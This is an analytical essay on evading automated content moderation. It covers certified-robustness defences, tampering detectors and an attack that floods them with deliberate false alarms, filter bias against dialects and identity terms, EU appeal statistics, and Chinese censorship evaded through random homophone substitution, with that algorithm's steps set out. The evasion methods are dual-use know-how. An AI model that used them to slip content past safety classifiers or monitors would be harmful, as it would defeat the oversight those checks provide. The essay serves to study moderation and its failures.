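The decision might still survive three replacements, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Zeng and colleagues tighten the limit by noting that a copy already labelled "harmless" has no "toxic" vote to lose. If only 70% of the affected copies had voted "toxic", three replacements would lower the "toxic" share of the vote by at most 0.199 instead of 0.284, leaving at least 0.501, a bare majority. That figure depends on estimating which copies an attacker would affect. Chai and colleagues object that such calculations treat all words as equally likely targets, while real attackers choose the most influential ones.

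Longer posts have too many possible copies to check them all. A 200-word post has more than a trillion trillion possible copies that keep 20 words each. The operator therefore classifies a random sample of them, and the guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 95%.

Zeng and colleagues used this method to guarantee that, for more than half of the texts in a news collection, replacing any five words would not change the classifier's label. For more than half of a set of film-review sentences, the guarantee covered any two words. Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but gives the classifier less text to work with. In a comparison on news texts in *MaskPure* (2024), hiding 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy and a typical guarantee against one replacement, while hiding 90% gave 91.1% accuracy and a guarantee against five.

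News stories suit this method because many of their words point to the topic, but a post may break a rule with a single word. If that word is the only sign of toxicity in the 20-word example, 90% of the copies don't contain it, so the vote would probably be "not toxic" even if nobody had altered the post.

The guarantee also leaves out some real evasions. It covers a misspelling or a new code word for "ham", since each replaces one word, provided the classifier got the plain version right and the rest of the post stays the same. It doesn't cover "h a m", which turns one word into three, or harmless padding, which adds new words. Nor does it cover a post written entirely in new slang, which differs too much from any plain version.

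*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to added and removed words by deleting random words from the copies instead of hiding them. On restaurant and business reviews averaging 134 words, its two versions guaranteed against an average of only 0.77 and 0.99 edits, counting misclassified reviews as zero. *CluCERT* (2025) applies the voting method to large language models, replacing some words with similar ones.

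Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a proxy for a change in meaning. Sometimes one edit should change the decision. A classifier guaranteed to keep the same label when any single word is added must label "you're an idiot" and "you're not an idiot" the same way, which is the mistake Perspective kept making.

### Detectors that flag tampering

An operator can leave the classifier unchanged and add a second program that looks for signs of tampering and sends suspicious posts to a person. One such detector replaces rare words with common synonyms. If the classifier's score then drops a lot, someone may have chosen the rare words to influence the classifier.

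In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) tested three detectors of altered text on news texts and film reviews. They were usually good at telling texts altered by a synonym-swapping attack from unaltered ones, with accuracy of around 90% on news. Rusert then altered texts in a way that set off the detector but still let the classifier label them correctly. Detection accuracy fell by an average of 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and the type of text. The average drop was 37 points on news and long film reviews but more than 50 on reviews of about 20 words, which are closer in length to many social media posts.

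Someone who can cause false alarms can flood the reviewers with posts that need no attention, until the reviewers stop trusting the detector or the company switches it off. Three people read the texts alongside both programs' labels. They agreed with the detector on 41% of the false alarms, 67% of the texts from an ordinary attack and 87% of the unaltered texts.

"False alarm" is a debatable term here, since somebody had altered these texts. Rusert counts the alarms as errors because the changes did not fool the classifier. The attack also needs the scores of both programs, which ordinary users don't have.

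A simple check recovered much of the loss by overriding the detector's alarm when the classifier was very confident of its label. Texts that evade a classifier often do so only narrowly, as the propaganda sentence beginning with "Given" did, so high confidence suggests that the alarm is false. For the synonym-based detector on news texts, the check raised accuracy on the deliberate false alarms from 34.9% to 82.6%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%, because some of those attacks make the classifier confident in a wrong label. Retraining helped much less: after training on deliberate false alarms, another detector identified only 12% to 16% of new ones correctly, up from 3% to 11%.

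### Mistakes, computing and upkeep

Most posts are unaltered, so even a small loss of accuracy on them can outweigh what a defence gains on altered text. The table shows accuracy on unaltered text with and without two of the defences. This version of the corrector replaces unknown words with a neutral one, and the masking hides 90% of the words.

| Defence | Task | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
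|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Film reviews | 90.3% | 88.3% |
| Spelling correction | Recognising paraphrases | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| Random masking | Spam | 93.5% | 86.9% |
| Random masking | Star ratings of reviews | 69.3% | 57.2% |

The corrector did worse on paraphrases because it changed some correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words alone avoided that loss but gave slightly less protection against two-letter attacks. Adversarial training caused a smaller loss in Kurita and colleagues' main test, where it lowered BERT's F1 score on unaltered comments from 0.685 to 0.653.

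Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, 1% of them altered, and installs a corrector that performs as it did on film reviews. Accuracy would fall by two points on the 990,000 ordinary posts and rise by about 29 points on the 10,000 altered ones, so the corrector would cause 19,800 extra mistakes and prevent roughly 2,900. It would reduce the total number of mistakes only if more than about 6% of posts were altered. The total isn't enough to judge the corrector, because a missed threat may matter more than a wrongly removed joke, and the extra mistakes may mainly affect people who write in dialect or mix languages. Correcting only posts with unfamiliar spellings would reduce the number of extra mistakes.

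The computing power required varies even more. The smaller version of Jigsaw's byte-based model handled 1,000 comments a second on one specialised chip, with a typical delay of 45 milliseconds. The larger version that Jigsaw put into service took about 200 milliseconds under light traffic. Huang and colleagues classify 1,000 copies of a text for each decision, and 4,000 to certify it. At 1,000 copies per post, a chip like Jigsaw's could handle about one post a second, so a million posts a day would need about twelve chips. A medium-sized platform could afford that. A platform with a billion posts a day would need about 12,000 chips, and using a large language model as the classifier would multiply that number again.

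Detectors' false alarms take up reviewers' time even when nobody is altering text to evade moderation. The synonym-based detector wrongly flagged 12% to 20% of Rusert's unaltered news texts, depending on the classifier it was protecting. At 12%, a million permitted posts a day would produce 120,000 false alarms, which would take reviewers 1,000 hours to check at 30 seconds each.

All of these defences except the certified ones depend on examples or assumptions that go out of date. When a new code word appears, the operator has to notice it, collect and label examples, retrain the classifier, and check that it doesn't flag innocent uses of the word.

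Retraining can also weaken a classifier without the operator noticing. Górski and colleagues tried two standard changes to their training method, and both slightly improved results on texts like those in the training data. But on the separate set of 520 prompts, the average F1 score across the five categories fell from 0.70 to 0.66 with one change and to 0.61 with the other. An operator who tested only on texts like the training data would have chosen the version that scored 0.61.

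## Whose legitimate speech do stricter filters remove?

In most tests, filters wrongly flag harmless posts more often when the writer uses African American English, mentions being gay, Jewish or Muslim, or repeats an insult to answer it. Tightening a filter to catch altered text usually adds to these mistakes. Because most posts break no rule, even a small rise in the error rate affects many people.

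### Twenty good posts for each extra bad one

The invented platform in the first section received a million posts, 1% of which broke the rules. The table compares its filter with a stricter one. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Original filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden posts caught | 90% | 95% |
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | 1% | 2% |
| Forbidden posts removed | 9,000 | 9,500 |
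| Permitted posts removed | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 52% | 68% |

The stricter filter removes 500 more forbidden posts but also 9,900 more permitted ones, or about 20 for each additional forbidden post. Removing that many permitted posts may be justified to stop death threats, but probably not to stop mild rudeness.

The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose one community writes 10% of the permitted posts, and the original filter wrongly flags 2% of its posts but only 1% of everyone else's. The community's posts then make up 1,980 of the 10,890 wrongful removals, or 18%.

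The rarity of violations also affects which model a platform should choose. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave language models about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. One model, OLMo-2-7B, wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless texts and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Another, Qwen2.5-32B, flagged 19% and missed 9%. Hu compares models by their expected cost per post:

cost = (1 − p) × false positive rate + p × w × false negative rate,

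where p is the share of posts that are harmful and w is how many times worse a miss is than a wrongful flag. If 1% of posts are harmful, OLMo costs less unless a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a wrongful flag, even though it misses more than half of the harmful posts. Some of the harmless texts were written to look dangerous, so both models would probably flag fewer everyday posts.

### Words for who people are

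*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) reports that in August 2017, Perspective gave "I am a man" a toxicity score of 0.20, "I am a gay man" 0.57 and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87. People often use the words for minorities when abusing them, so most of Perspective's training comments that contained these words were toxic. There were too few harmless uses for the model to learn that the words themselves are neutral. Jigsaw then gave harmless examples more weight in training. This improved the scores of these sentences, but Jiang and Vosoughi still found similar mistakes in others three years later.

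Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services in 2024 and found the same problem (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). The table shows the results for two collections of real posts, one with openly hateful comments and one with mostly implied hatred. About half of the texts in each collection were harmless.

| Service | Open hatred: harmless flagged | Open hatred: hateful missed | Implied hatred: harmless flagged | Implied hatred: hateful missed |
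|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service caught nearly all the open hatred but also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. OpenAI's service and Perspective missed more than half of the implied hatred. Better thresholds might have prevented some of these errors, because the services were often better at ranking texts by hatefulness than at making yes-or-no decisions.

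The texts about some groups may have been harder to judge, so these error rates don't show that the words for a group caused the mistakes. To test this, the researchers changed only those words in sentences, for example by replacing a term for a minority with one for the majority. In harmless sentences, terms for gay people raised the score by an average of 0.24, while terms for Latin American people raised it little or not at all. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

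The team also read a sample of 928 texts that the services had supposedly flagged by mistake. Harmless mentions of a group accounted for 6% to 27% of the labels they assigned, depending on the service. Counter-speech, which answers or condemns abuse, accounted for another 6% to 9%. A reply such as "Stop calling us vermin" contains the insult it objects to, so a classifier that relies on individual words tends to flag it. But in 11% to 24% of cases, the team thought the text was hateful or couldn't decide, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower than the table suggests.

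### The dialect penalty

Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections and found racial bias in every one. Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the training tweets. When Sap's team told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labellers were less likely to call it offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews both studies.

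Newer tests find the same pattern in some filters but not all. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that an open toxicity model's average score for African American English was 1.8 times its average for standard American English. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite 4,616 requests for an image generator in five dialects, then ran several filters on all the versions. Because the requests were matched, the results can't be explained by people saying ruder things in one dialect. One open filter flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English, and it fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English.

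To check whether the filter was reacting to any unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard versions until they were as far from the original as the dialect versions were, as measured with a language model. The typing errors did not have the same effect, so the dialect features themselves seem to have caused most of the difference.

Dialect can make a filter too lenient as well as too strict. OpenAI's moderation service caught 30.0% of harmful requests in standard English, but only 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

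This test's weak point is the language model's imitation of dialect. One rewritten request describes a laptop "sittin' on them wrinkled sheets", and real speakers might find such phrasing exaggerated. Translating everything back into standard English with a second model showed that the meaning was preserved, but not that anyone writes this way.

Kim and colleagues largely removed the gap in one filter by training it on equal numbers of examples from each dialect, which suggests that unbalanced training data was a major cause. Platforms could therefore narrow the gap without loosening the filter's threshold, although collecting enough labelled examples of a less common dialect may be difficult.

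### Reclaimed slurs and sex education

Members of a minority sometimes use a slur for their own group in a friendly or proud way. HateCheck, a set of test sentences that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, includes such uses. Sabadin and colleagues recount that the four models tested classified only about 18% to 40% of them correctly. The same models classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained many harmless swear words and few friendly slurs.

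Perspective did much worse on swearing in a later test. Piedras and colleagues gave it 18 harmless sentences with swear words, such as an excited announcement of a new job, and it labeled all 18 toxic. They designed the sentences to expose Perspective's weaknesses, so its error rate on ordinary swearing was probably lower.

Filters can also mistake friendly insults for abuse. In a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, a toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, partly as practice for dealing with real hostility. A program that scores each tweet separately can't detect that the target is a friend who takes the insult as a joke.

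The evidence on health and sex education consists mostly of individual cases, such as a TikTok creator whose video about sexual assault was removed. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* mentions "vital health information" among the material that platforms wrongly removed, but gives no rate. These cases show that such removals happen, but they don't show whether filters remove health posts more often than other harmless posts.

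### A possible feedback loop

Wrongful removals could make a filter's bias worse over time. People who lose harmless posts start to disguise the words that seem to have triggered the removals. The platform then trains its filter to recognise the disguises, and the filter learns to treat them as signs of a violation. If one community uses a disguised word more than others do, its members lose more posts and have to invent another disguise.

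Interviewed for *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun said that TikTok users of all backgrounds disguise words, but that those who most feared suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. This is evidence of what users fear, and Calhoun noted that there were no public statistics showing whose posts TikTok actually removed.

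Filters also learn to recognize disguised text. Jigsaw's byte-based model became better at handling comments with substituted letters. Large platforms use automated systems to detect emojis used as code for selling illegal drugs, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*.

The final step, in which a filter learns to penalize a community's own disguised words, is still conjecture. Calhoun gives an example of how it might begin. Some TikTok users wrote "lesbian" as "le$bean", which the app's text-to-speech program read aloud as "le dollar bean", and lesbian users adopted the phrase as a name for themselves. If the phrase appeared in a filter's training data mainly in posts that moderators had removed, the filter could learn to treat it as a sign of harmful content, as Perspective once did with "gay". Researchers could test for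 this by scoring harmless sentences with "lesbian" and with "le dollar bean", before and after a platform retrains its filter.

In a related and better documented loop, AI developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their paper on Perspective's closure that this removed a disproportionate amount of African American English, reclaimed slurs and writing about gay and transgender people. Models trained on the remaining text had fewer examples of harmless uses of such language. A platform that uses such a model for moderation may therefore repeat Perspective's mistakes, though how often this happens is unknown.

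### Abuse can silence people too

*Lost in Moderation* argues that loosening a filter to spare these writers may also expose them to more abuse, and that some of them may then stop posting or leave. This argument is serious because the groups whose harmless posts get wrongly flagged are often the targets of the hatred that filters miss.

But the evidence that abuse drives its targets away is weaker than one might expect. In a survey cited by Piedras and colleagues, 41% of American adults said they had experienced harassment online. Yet when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds in an experiment, those people spent less time on the sites, which suggests that toxic posts hold people's attention on average.

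Average time spent on a site can hide the effect of abuse on its targets, who matter most here. Suppose 5% of users are targets and spend half as much time on the site because of the abuse, while everyone else spends 5% more because of it. Total time on the site rises by about 2%. Someone may also keep reading but stop writing, which a measure of time wouldn't detect. A better study would count targets' posts before and after the abuse and compare them with posts by similar people who had not been abused.

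The evidence that weak enforcement can endanger people offline is stronger. Sabadin and colleagues cite a Facebook-commissioned assessment that concluded the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's systems failed to deal properly with posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

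Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful and harmless sentences with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but were still close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. If a filter can barely distinguish hatred from ordinary speech in a language, changing its threshold either silences more of that language's speakers or protects them less. To reduce both errors, the platform needs better training data or moderators who speak the language.

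### Reasons, appeals and error rates in EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users several ways to challenge a platform's decision. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post must explain why and disclose any use of automated tools. Article 20 lets users complain to the platform for free. If that fails, Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. The Act also requires an easy way to report illegal posts, under Article 16.

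Very large platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and fully or partly reversed 39.1% of their original decisions, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that hear disputes, received more than 24,000 between April 2025 and March 2026. It hears disputes about posts that platforms left up as well as posts and accounts they removed. When it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

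These figures show that platforms later judged many of their own removals to be mistakes. They don't mean that platforms get 39% or 59% of all decisions wrong, because most people never appeal, and those with a good case are more likely to appeal.

Error rates for automated tools would give a broader picture, and the act requires platforms to publish them. The reports for the second half of 2025 were the first in a common format, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) presents as a way to compare platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the results. In the table, precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of violations that the tools flagged.

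| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.002 |

Facebook can report near-perfect accuracy while missing almost half of violations because violations are rare. On the invented platform with a million posts, a filter with Facebook's precision and recall would miss 4,800 forbidden posts and wrongly remove about 217 permitted ones, but it would still classify about 99.5% of posts correctly. YouTube's recall would mean its tools caught almost nothing, so YouTube may have calculated the figure differently from the others.

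The platforms calculated these numbers themselves, and the reports don't show whose posts the tools wrongly removed. The act requires separate figures for each official EU language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Even complete figures by language would not show a bias against a dialect or against posts that mention being gay.

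The public database of platforms' reasons for their moderation decisions is incomplete. X reported taking 20.9 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contained none of them. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions, not counting advertisements, and the database contained 170,000.

Appeals should soon become easier on Facebook and Instagram. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made promises from Meta legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to simplify appeals and to put the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from as many as 20. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, objects that this leaves other problems unsolved, including unjustified account suspensions.

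Platforms can also be fined under the act for catching too little. Three days later, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company facing such a fine might make its filters stricter for everyone. However, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies that include verifying advertisers' identities, exchanging warnings with banks and training human reviewers, none of which requires a lower threshold for removing ordinary users' posts.

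## What changes when the filter enforces state censorship?

The appeals and published error rates that EU law requires help users when a platform misapplies a reasonable rule, but they help much less when the rule itself is unjust. A state may use the same software to enforce a ban on criticizing its leaders. In that case, a more accurate filter silences more critics, and a disguised post that gets past it is a small gain for free speech.

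### Where moderation ends and censorship begins

The vegetarian forum's ban on selling meat is moderation. The owner wrote the rule, members can read it and argue about it, and the ham seller risks only losing an account. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), an American civil liberties group, defines digital censorship as state action that breaches the state's human rights obligations by suppressing online communication or punishing speakers. A state can do this directly or by pressuring companies. To tell moderation from censorship, it helps to ask who makes the rule, whether people can read it and appeal, and whether they risk punishment.

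In China, the Communist Party decides what counts as harmful, and private companies have to find and remove it. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that users generally don't know how platforms reach their decisions and have no formal way to appeal. Baidu, the Chinese search company, says its moderation tools have helped the police in more than 100 criminal cases. Those tools focus on fraud and cybercrime, but political posts flagged by a filter could reach the police in the same way.

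Some laws in democracies fall in between. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave platforms 24 hours to remove "manifestly illegal" posts after a complaint, and fined them if they failed. India's 2021 rules gave platforms 36 hours after an order from a government agency, and a platform's employees could go to prison if it refused. These laws were public, and Germany later made it easier to appeal. But no court had to rule that a post was illegal before it came down, and the penalties gave companies good reason to remove doubtful posts. The Center for Democracy & Technology lists Russia, Venezuela and Vietnam among the countries that adopted or proposed laws similar to Germany's.

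### The prior-restraint argument

A prior restraint restricts speech before it is published, or before a court has ruled on whether it is legal. In 2020, Emma Llansó argued in *No Amount of "AI" in Content Moderation Will Solve Filtering's Prior-Restraint Problem* that filtering posts before publication is a prior restraint, however accurate the filter becomes.

In *The digital prior restraint*, Vargas Penagos (2025) draws parallels between filters and older forms of censorship. Printers once needed a licence before they could publish a book, and a filter likewise checks every post before anyone can read it. If the filter blocks a post, the writer has to appeal and explain why it should appear. News may lose its value while the writer waits. The filter also assesses each post before that post has had any effect, so its decision is partly guesswork. Fewer errors would mean fewer appeals, but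 every post would still have to pass the filter before publication.

European courts accept much of this reasoning but have not concluded that filters are forbidden. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights declined to ban prior restraints but said they call for "the most careful scrutiny". The EU's highest court has since required a particularly tight legal framework for upload filters. In practice, an automated filter lets permitted posts through at once, unlike a licensing office, and hardly anyone objects when it blocks spam or a threat. In an otherwise critical account, the digital rights group EFF acknowledges that automation can also spare human moderators some of the horrific material that damages their mental health.

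The European reply depends on safeguards that work. Meta acted on 66.6 million Facebook posts under its nudity rules in the last quarter of 2024. Users appealed 3.1 million of these decisions, and Meta restored about 1.3 million posts as a result. Appeals corrected many mistakes, though mostly for the users who appealed. The reply fails where there is no formal appeal, as on Chinese platforms.

During the debate on the Digital Services Act, a European Parliament committee proposed a compromise that would have banned automated filtering before publication, except to detect bots or material that a court or qualified staff had already judged plainly illegal. The final law did not include the ban, which would have ruled out most uses of text classifiers at that stage, since an altered post is usually new text that a program has to interpret.

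### Why homophones work in Chinese

Chinese platforms combine lists of forbidden words, classifiers and human reviewers. They also push some posts down in search results and feeds instead of deleting them. According to Ryan and colleagues, Baidu's software first sorts posts into high-risk and standard queues. People then handle satire, coded speech and anything else that depends on context, and their decisions go back into the training data.

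Users have long evaded the word lists with homophones, words that sound alike but have different meanings. "Harmonise" (和谐, *héxié*) became slang for censorship because officials spoke of a harmonious society. When users could no longer rely on that word, they wrote "river crab" (河蟹, *héxiè*), which sounds the same except for the tone of its second syllable.

Chinese has far more homophones than English. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) counted 12,166 characters in posts on the social network Sina Weibo but only 419 basic sounds, ignoring tone, an average of about 29 characters per sound. A writer can therefore replace each character in a forbidden word with another that sounds the same. A program that compares characters won't find a match, but readers can usually recover the word by saying it to themselves.

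A popular substitute such as "river crab" soon stops working, because the censor can add it to the list too. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues tried to solve this problem by choosing a different substitute each time.

### Random homophones on Sina Weibo

They began with 4,441 posts that Weibo had censored and picked out 422 words that had probably caused the removals. For each word, their program did the following:

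1. It listed every character with the same sound as each character in the word, ignoring tone.
2. It scored each combination by adding up how common its characters were among characters with the same sound. A pair at the 80th and 70th percentiles would score 150.
3. It kept the 20 highest-scoring combinations and picked one at random.

A post with two forbidden words thus had 400 possible versions. Most substitutes were meaningless, but their characters were common and often appeared side by side in innocent posts. A censor who banned the substitutes would block those posts too. The program also shortened forbidden phrases of four or more characters to two or three, because long strings rarely occur by chance and a censor can ban them without blocking many innocent posts.

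The researchers then used 12 new accounts to post 608 of the censored messages, each once in its original wording and once with homophones. They checked every minute for 48 hours which posts other users could see.

| Outcome | Original wording | With homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Visible to other users at some point | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Gone for other reasons, such as a closed account | 195 | 62 |
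| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |
| Average life of individually removed posts | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

Slightly more of the altered posts than the unaltered ones got past the first automated check, and those that Weibo later removed had stayed up three times as long. A few extra hours can matter a great deal for news of a protest. But about the same share of altered and unaltered posts were still up at the end, so the homophones mostly delayed censorship rather than preventing it.

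Even the threefold difference in delay is less certain than it looks, because it compares 177 altered posts with only 31 originals. Most of the originals that disappeared did so in some other way, probably when Weibo closed or froze six of the 12 accounts. The delays for altered posts also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.51 hours. More than half of the originals survived, although Weibo had censored the same messages before. The researchers suggest that the censors cared less about old news from accounts with no followers. A well-known writer posting about a current protest might have lost both the original and the altered post within minutes.

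To test whether people could read the altered posts, the researchers hired 22 native Chinese speakers online and had three of them read each post. Readers reported difficulty in only 52 of 1,824 readings, and for 605 of the 608 posts a majority had no trouble. Yet they identified all the original words in just 30% of readings, and at least half of them in 60%. A reader can follow a post without recovering every word, but the study relied on readers' own reports of understanding. It had also told them that some words were replaced, which may have helped. But they were reading old posts by strangers, and a writer's own followers would probably do better.

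The estimate of the burden on censors starts with the innocent posts that happen to contain a substitute for a forbidden word. Scaled up to the 100 million posts that Weibo carried each day, these averaged about 47,000 a day for each forbidden word. Banning the substitutes for all 422 words would therefore have blocked nearly 20 million posts a day, a fifth of the total. A human censor reading 50 posts a minute would have needed more than 15 hours a day for each word. Covering all the words would have taken about 6,600 hours a day, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts. The estimate may be too low, since it averages over the different substitutes for a word, and a censor would have to check them all.

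The estimate of 800 workers assumes that only people can tell a disguised word from a coincidence. A classifier as fast as Jigsaw's smaller byte-based model would process 20 million posts on one chip in under six hours. It would make mistakes, and a large language model would be slower, but neither is likely to need 800 workers. The experiment showed how to overwhelm censorship that relies on word lists and human readers, but a censor with good classifiers relies less on both.

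### A campaign against puns

On October 11, 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and the Ministry of Education announced a campaign to standardise language online. The notice, which Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces, targets distortions of the sound, shape or meaning of words, invented slang and the "abuse" of obscure expressions. Local officials were to clean up prominent places in particular, such as trending lists, home pages and recommended posts, and make it easier for the public to report violations.

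The regulator said it wanted to protect minors and create a healthier environment for them. PEN International's *China* treats the campaign as an attack on the euphemisms, puns and code words that people use to get around censorship. Both explanations may be partly true, since teenagers do use a lot of slang. But under a rule against obscure expressions, a censor no longer has to prove what a disguised post means, because the disguise is itself a violation, even if the hidden word is harmless.

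According to HRIC's *Weekly Brief* (2024), Chinese users replied that censorship had created the problem, because platforms had banned so many words that people had to use abbreviations, variant characters and homophones. The altered captions on Chinese film recaps suggest that the complaint is right about many everyday words, though creators also disguise words that nobody has banned.

Later measures have dealt more with AI than with spelling. A national standard issued in 2025 requires companies that offer generative AI to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". After the party's leadership met on internet governance late that year, the China analyst Bill Bishop said the authorities had begun to treat AI as a tool of social control as well as an industry to regulate, according to Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and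 surveillance* (2025).

### Language models as censors

In March 2025 the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, described hundreds of gigabytes of data from an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the data. It consisted of articles, mostly from 2024, each with the same instructions for a language model. The model was to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and place the article in one of 38 categories, so that the results could be used to monitor public opinion. Military matters, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. "Social developments" included emergencies and people's grievances about living conditions.

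Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) cites the leak as a sign that AI is replacing human censors. That may be happening, but the leak is only indirect evidence. The model's instructions cover sorting articles by subject, but not deleting them or decoding disguised words. Nobody has established who wrote the instructions or what happened to the results, and the China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu was the source.

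Sorting posts by subject could still harm people who use coded speech. A censor may only need to know what a post is about, while a moderator looking for insults has to work out what it says about someone, which is why sarcasm causes so much trouble. In earlier research that Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues cite, King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors mainly removed posts encouraging collective action, whether the posts supported the government or opposed it. If a post gives a time, a place and a reason to gather, a language model can probably tell that it concerns a protest even when the writer has disguised the word "protest". The censor can then hold the post for a person to read.

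Human reviewers still do much of this work. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found that Chinese companies wanted reviewers with "political acumen" and an eye for emerging topics. The most common salary for a junior reviewer was only 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, about $420 to $840. Reviewers were expected to remove posts, report the software's mistakes, and flag new slang and coded political references so that engineers could improve the software. A new code word may therefore work until enough people use it for a reviewer to notice. Language models miss many disguised posts in Chinese moderation benchmarks, but those benchmarks contain mostly abuse, spam and fraud, so they are weak evidence about political posts.

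The rules on training data could hinder the censors. Citizen Lab's *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (2025) warns that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to produce output that agrees with the state. Such a model may also know less about events the state has tried to erase, and so fail to recognise allusions to them. This is a guess, and a company could avoid the problem by training its censorship model separately on banned posts.

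Language also limits what the software can do. Commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian poorly because these languages have too few speakers to make a good model profitable. Ryan and colleagues describe a state-funded laboratory in Beijing developing models for them, partly to monitor public opinion. Platforms also need better training data to stop misjudging harmless posts in neglected languages, but a filter that understands Uyghur well may be more dangerous for a Uyghur writer in China than one that doesn't.

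The risk of punishment also changes the value of evasion. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, sells a moderation system that keeps detailed logs and assigns users risk scores based on their behaviour. A homophone may get a post published today, but if the platform keeps a copy, a better model could decode it next year and connect it to the writer. That risk is much more serious for a dissident than for a seller of smoked ham.

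### Arabic without its dots

In May 2021, many people complained that Facebook and Twitter had removed their posts about the bombing of Gaza or about Israeli efforts to displace Palestinian families from the Sheikh Jarrah district of Jerusalem. Some Arabic speakers responded by leaving the dots off their letters, as Al-Monitor (2021) reported from Egypt. The letters for *b*, *t* and *th* (ب, ت and ث) differ only in their dots, which early Arabic writing did not use. Language Magazine compares the effect to writing "b" and "d" in English without the straight line, so that each looks like "o". Fluent readers can work out the words from context, but the software of the time generally could not.

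Websites soon did the conversion automatically. Tajawz, a site that disguised Arabic text for the same purpose, had nearly a million visits within days of its launch on May 17, according to The National. Undotted script did get past Instagram's hate-speech filters, according to internal Facebook documents described in Arab News' *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*. The same article describes Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza who avoided words such as "martyr" and put symbols or spaces between the letters of militant groups' names. He still lost his account and had to start again for the 17th time. He believed Facebook had banned him for doing his job.

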